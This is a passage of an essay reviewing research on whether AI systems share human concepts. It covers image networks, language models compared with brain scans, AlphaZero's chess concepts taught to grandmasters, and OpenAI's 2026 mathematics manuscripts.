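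In an online game called ClickMe, players highlight the parts of a photograph that help to identify the object. The researchers also compared the players' maps with the parts that most affected each network's answer. The network that best matched people accounted for about half the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people much less well, because they relied on background textures and even watermarks.

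This rise and fall looks like Olah's curve, but in at least one of the comparisons the fall began too early, at 70% accuracy on ImageNet, which is well below human level. People can also understand the concept of a watermark. It helps a network only if photographs of one kind of object tend to come from the same source, and a system with wider experience would have little use for it. Some of the strangeness in these networks therefore comes from quirks of their data and may not tell us much about superior minds.

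Earlier studies that Linsley and colleagues review found that more accurate networks made decisions, and even mistakes, more like people's. So a network's predictions can become more like ours while the features it uses to make them become less like ours.

The gap is not a necessary price of accuracy. In the 2023 work, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks with an extra penalty:

total error = recognition error + λ × (mismatch with human maps),

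where λ sets how much the mismatch counts. Players of ClickMe had supplied maps for 200,000 photographs. On average, the six networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did. The t-statistics were between 5.3 and 6.9, which indicates that the gains were reliable but not how large they were. Earlier work had found that this training did not reduce accuracy. Several sets of features can apparently support the same performance, and ordinary training has no reason to choose ours.

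These results come from only 28 photographs and from neurons that the experimenters chose because they seemed to respond to faces. The comparison with human players used far more photographs and supports the same conclusion.

### Choosing the odd one out

Another way to compare concepts is to show three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Given a lemon, a hammer and a spanner, someone who picks the lemon is grouping the tools together. With enough of these choices, researchers can map how alike any two objects seem.

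Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used such judgements in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. They argued that people organise objects at several levels at once, from breeds of dog up to living and non-living things, and that image networks do not capture all of these levels. They trained one network to imitate human choices and used it to adjust others. The adjusted networks matched human judgements more closely and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images. The improvement on unfamiliar images is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because if the human way of organising objects were arbitrary, there would be little reason to expect it to help with tasks unrelated to imitating people.

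Also in 2025, Changde Du and colleagues found a good match without any adjustment of this kind. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from a language model and from a model that also accepts images. They summarised the choices with 66 dimensions, many of which had a plain meaning, such as whether something is an animal or food. But these models had learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people state outright that lemons are food. The match shows that the models absorbed our categories, but not whether they would have found those categories on their own.

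### Language models and brain scans

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with human brains using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. In most of them, a person in a scanner and a language model received the same material, such as a story. The researchers fitted a linear function to predict brain activity from the model's activity, then measured how well it predicted new scans.

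Antonello and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in a model's size improves these predictions by about the same amount. Two other studies also found that larger models fit better. But a larger model supplies more numbers for the linear function to use, which could improve the fit even if the model had learned nothing. Lin and colleagues checked this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. After this correction, larger models fitted the brain no better, and the improvement from training may even have shrunk with size. The similarity scores between networks had the same weakness.

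Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child to hear, fitted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training improved the models' text prediction but not their fit to brain activity.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models tend to resemble the brain more, although neither size nor skill at prediction fully explains the resemblance. Lin's result casts doubt on the effect of size. Hosseini's result suggests that the resemblance levels off, whereas optimists hope it will keep increasing and Olah expected it to fall. Most of these models were also far from surpassing people at understanding language, so they provide little evidence about the part of Olah's curve that matters most here, where systems surpass people.

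### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Networks that learn from human photographs and text could resemble us for that reason alone. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became better than the best human players.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They wrote 116 concepts as small programs, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops. They added formulas for material, threats and king safety from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that relies on human-written formulas. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training.

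Many of the concepts appeared, often after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also estimated how many pawns each type of piece was worth in the network's forecasts of who would win. After 128,000 steps, these values were close to the ones beginners learn. This is some of the best evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the network could not have learned the concepts from human records. People invented the rules of chess, but those rules don't assign values to the pieces.

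A few concepts followed Olah's curve. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network as AlphaZero improved, and then harder. Stockfish's measure of material became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 steps, when AlphaZero was probably already stronger than any person. AlphaZero may have replaced these measures with better ones, or kept something similar in a form that a linear probe cannot read. When McGrath and colleagues used a program to extract patterns from the later layers without looking for any particular concept, they could not explain most of what it found.

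Even a concept that a probe can read may differ slightly from ours. In 12 positions, a probe trained to read Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's network rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore an exchange of pieces that is under way, because another part of the program plays it out. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has to predict the result. If so, "who is ahead" means something slightly different in each program because the formula and the network work alongside different kinds of search.

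The network also contained at least one concept that it did not appear to use: Stockfish's measure of imbalance, which concerns the combinations of pieces each side has. Probes could read this measure from the early layers but not from the last one, and the measure had almost no weight in predicting the network's judgement of a position.

AlphaZero's chess developed differently from ours. It began training by choosing its first move almost at random from the 20 legal ones, and by the end its choice was about as uncertain as an even pick among seven. In recorded human games, the variety of first moves grew instead, from the equivalent of about 1.3 equally likely moves before 1800 to 3.7 in top games at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues point out that the human record leaves out most beginners, which may explain part of the difference.

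Copies of AlphaZero sometimes disagreed with one another. In one famous opening, experts consider two replies about equally good. Two copies gave roughly 90% of their probability to the first reply, while the other two gave 86% and 89% to the second. Both replies work, so success at chess could not determine which one a copy preferred. This disagreement is harmless in chess, but a similar one could arise over two equally productive ways of running an economy, even when people would prefer one of them.

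### What four grandmasters learned

AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find some and teach them to people.

They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's activity. AlphaZero considers many possible sequences of moves before it chooses one. Let z⁺ be the network's activity along the chosen sequence and z⁻ its activity along a worse one. The researchers looked for the v with the smallest total size, Σ|vᵢ|, that satisfies

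v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

Such a direction represents something that the chosen plan has more of throughout. Keeping the total small removes irrelevant detail. (They reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.)

The researchers then filtered out directions that were useless or already familiar. They gave examples of each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in such positions, and checked whether it then did better on new examples. They discarded the 97.6% of concepts that failed this test. They also removed 27.1% of the remainder because the activity produced by human games could describe them as well as the activity from AlphaZero's own games.

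Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

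Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for that mix of gains and losses. The improvement would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is less certain. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the players may simply have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think grandmasters look for such moves anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

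In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which are worth much less by the usual count. The sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved and left Black's king exposed. The explanation uses only ordinary chess vocabulary and is easy enough to follow, but the grandmaster had not known when to combine these ideas.

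No one could name the concept that this puzzle shares with the others in its group. Schut and colleagues describe it roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages, but admit that this description may miss much of the concept. The grandmaster who studied this group went from 0 correct answers out of 4 to 2, apparently after learning something from the examples that no one could fully put into words.

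These results fit Wentworth's expectation that AI systems will have some concepts that are new to us but that a person could learn, though they can't show how common such concepts are. The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network from a few examples, then tried them on some of the world's best chess players. The players would not have seen any concept that was too complicated to teach to a network this way.

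### Concepts with words in language models

Language models, unlike chess programs, produce words, so their vocabulary offers another way to search for familiar concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, many of which are whole words. The J-lens measures how a small change in the model's activity at one layer would affect what it says, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate

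J = average of (change in final activity at t′) / (change in this layer's activity at t),

where t is a position in the text and t′ is the same position or a later one. They average over 1,000 texts, because a single text would mostly show how the model uses a concept in that one case. Combining J with the model's last step, which turns activity into words, gives a list of words that the activity tends to make the model say.

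The list often contains words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done". When the model read faulty code, the lens picked out the fault. After the researchers suppressed this part of the activity, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

That last experiment is evidence of agreement in use, because the network reasoned worse without the concepts that have words. A probe shows only that someone can read a concept from a network. A training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it. The lens then showed words such as "honest" and "ethical"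 in those situations, and removing the corresponding activity undid most of the improvement.

The lens is poorly suited to finding alien concepts, however, because it can detect only concepts that have a name in the model's vocabulary, and in its basic form only those whose name is a single token. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens does not describe most of the model's features. Many of those features probably do routine work such as tracking grammar, but an unfamiliar concept with no human name would be among them too.

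A model may also use the same word as people but apply it to different cases. If some activity in the model makes it more likely to output "honest", that activity presumably represents something close to honesty in the texts the researchers used. But the model might still classify a carefully misleading true statement differently from most people.

### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

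On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, and the model had been given about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. If the claims are correct, this is the strongest case so far of a general system surpassing people in a field that depends on concepts.

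How much of the work is correct remains uncertain. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had written 300 of the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That is about 42% of the 719 manuscripts that remained after OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs by 10 October, and notes that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

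A proof that passes Lean may not solve the intended problem. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but a person has to check that the formal conclusion matches what mathematicians meant. If a definition accidentally leaves out the hard cases, a valid proof may establish something trivial. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. This is a small version of the translation problem, and mathematicians are unusually well placed to solve it because their concepts have exact definitions.

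Few mathematicians have yet said whether the proofs use familiar concepts. The clearest statement comes from Roman Sauer in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from the study of systems that change over time. He found this trick, along with two recent papers that rely on it, in the solutions to two problems he considers as different as could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Like AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, they used known ingredients in a new way.

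A less encouraging Australian report, ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The article attributes this to how the papers are written. Bad writing can make even a proof from familiar ideas impossible to follow, so his experience is weak evidence that the proof uses alien concepts.

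An earlier result hints at what happens once mathematicians have had time to study a machine's proof. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that this work has already inspired further developments. If that is true, people have learned from the proof and built on it, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making the claim.

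A finished proof also may not show how the model found it. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results, and a person edited the paper on the Riemann hypothesis to make it easier to read. Human mathematicians also tidy up their proofs before publishing. So the manuscripts may show only that the model can translate its results into our concepts, not that it thinks in them.

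In mathematics some translation always exists, because anyone who introduces a new concept in a formal proof has to define it in terms of old ones, though the definition might take a line or a thousand pages. Sauer's two cases suggest that short definitions are common enough for an expert to recognise his own ideas within days, but they are two out of several hundred, and people notice their own ideas more readily than unfamiliar ones.

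### Where there is no score to beat

AlphaZero could move beyond human ideas about chess because the rules of the game, rather than human opinion, decide who wins. If its concept of a threat differs from ours, the results of games can show which concept is more useful. Logic provides a similar test for proofs. There is no such independent test for consent or harm, so it is not clear what it would mean for a system to understand them better than we do. A system could predict our judgements, or the effects of an action, better than we can without having a better understanding of what consent or harm is.

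Chess also leaves out most of the reflective concepts, where Yudkowsky expects the largest mismatch. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's moves "not natural" and hard to spot, which describes how people see the moves. Schut and colleagues note that human players exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time, whereas AlphaZero learned only to play well. AlphaZero had never played a tired person, so it had no reason to form a concept of a trap that one would fall into.

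Few comparisons involve moral concepts, and their results are unclear. One study in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues compared language models with brain scans of people making moral judgements. Neither training the models on moral questions nor training them on the scans consistently made them more like the people's brains. Brain scans are a crude measure, so this does not show that the models lack our moral concepts.

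Suppose a hospital's AI counted patients as consenting to a treatment whenever it predicted that they would later be glad of it. Its predictions might be better than any doctor's, and nearly every patient it treated might be glad. Their gratitude would not settle whether they had consented, because someone can be glad of a treatment they never agreed to. By contrast, a grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can play the game out and see who wins.
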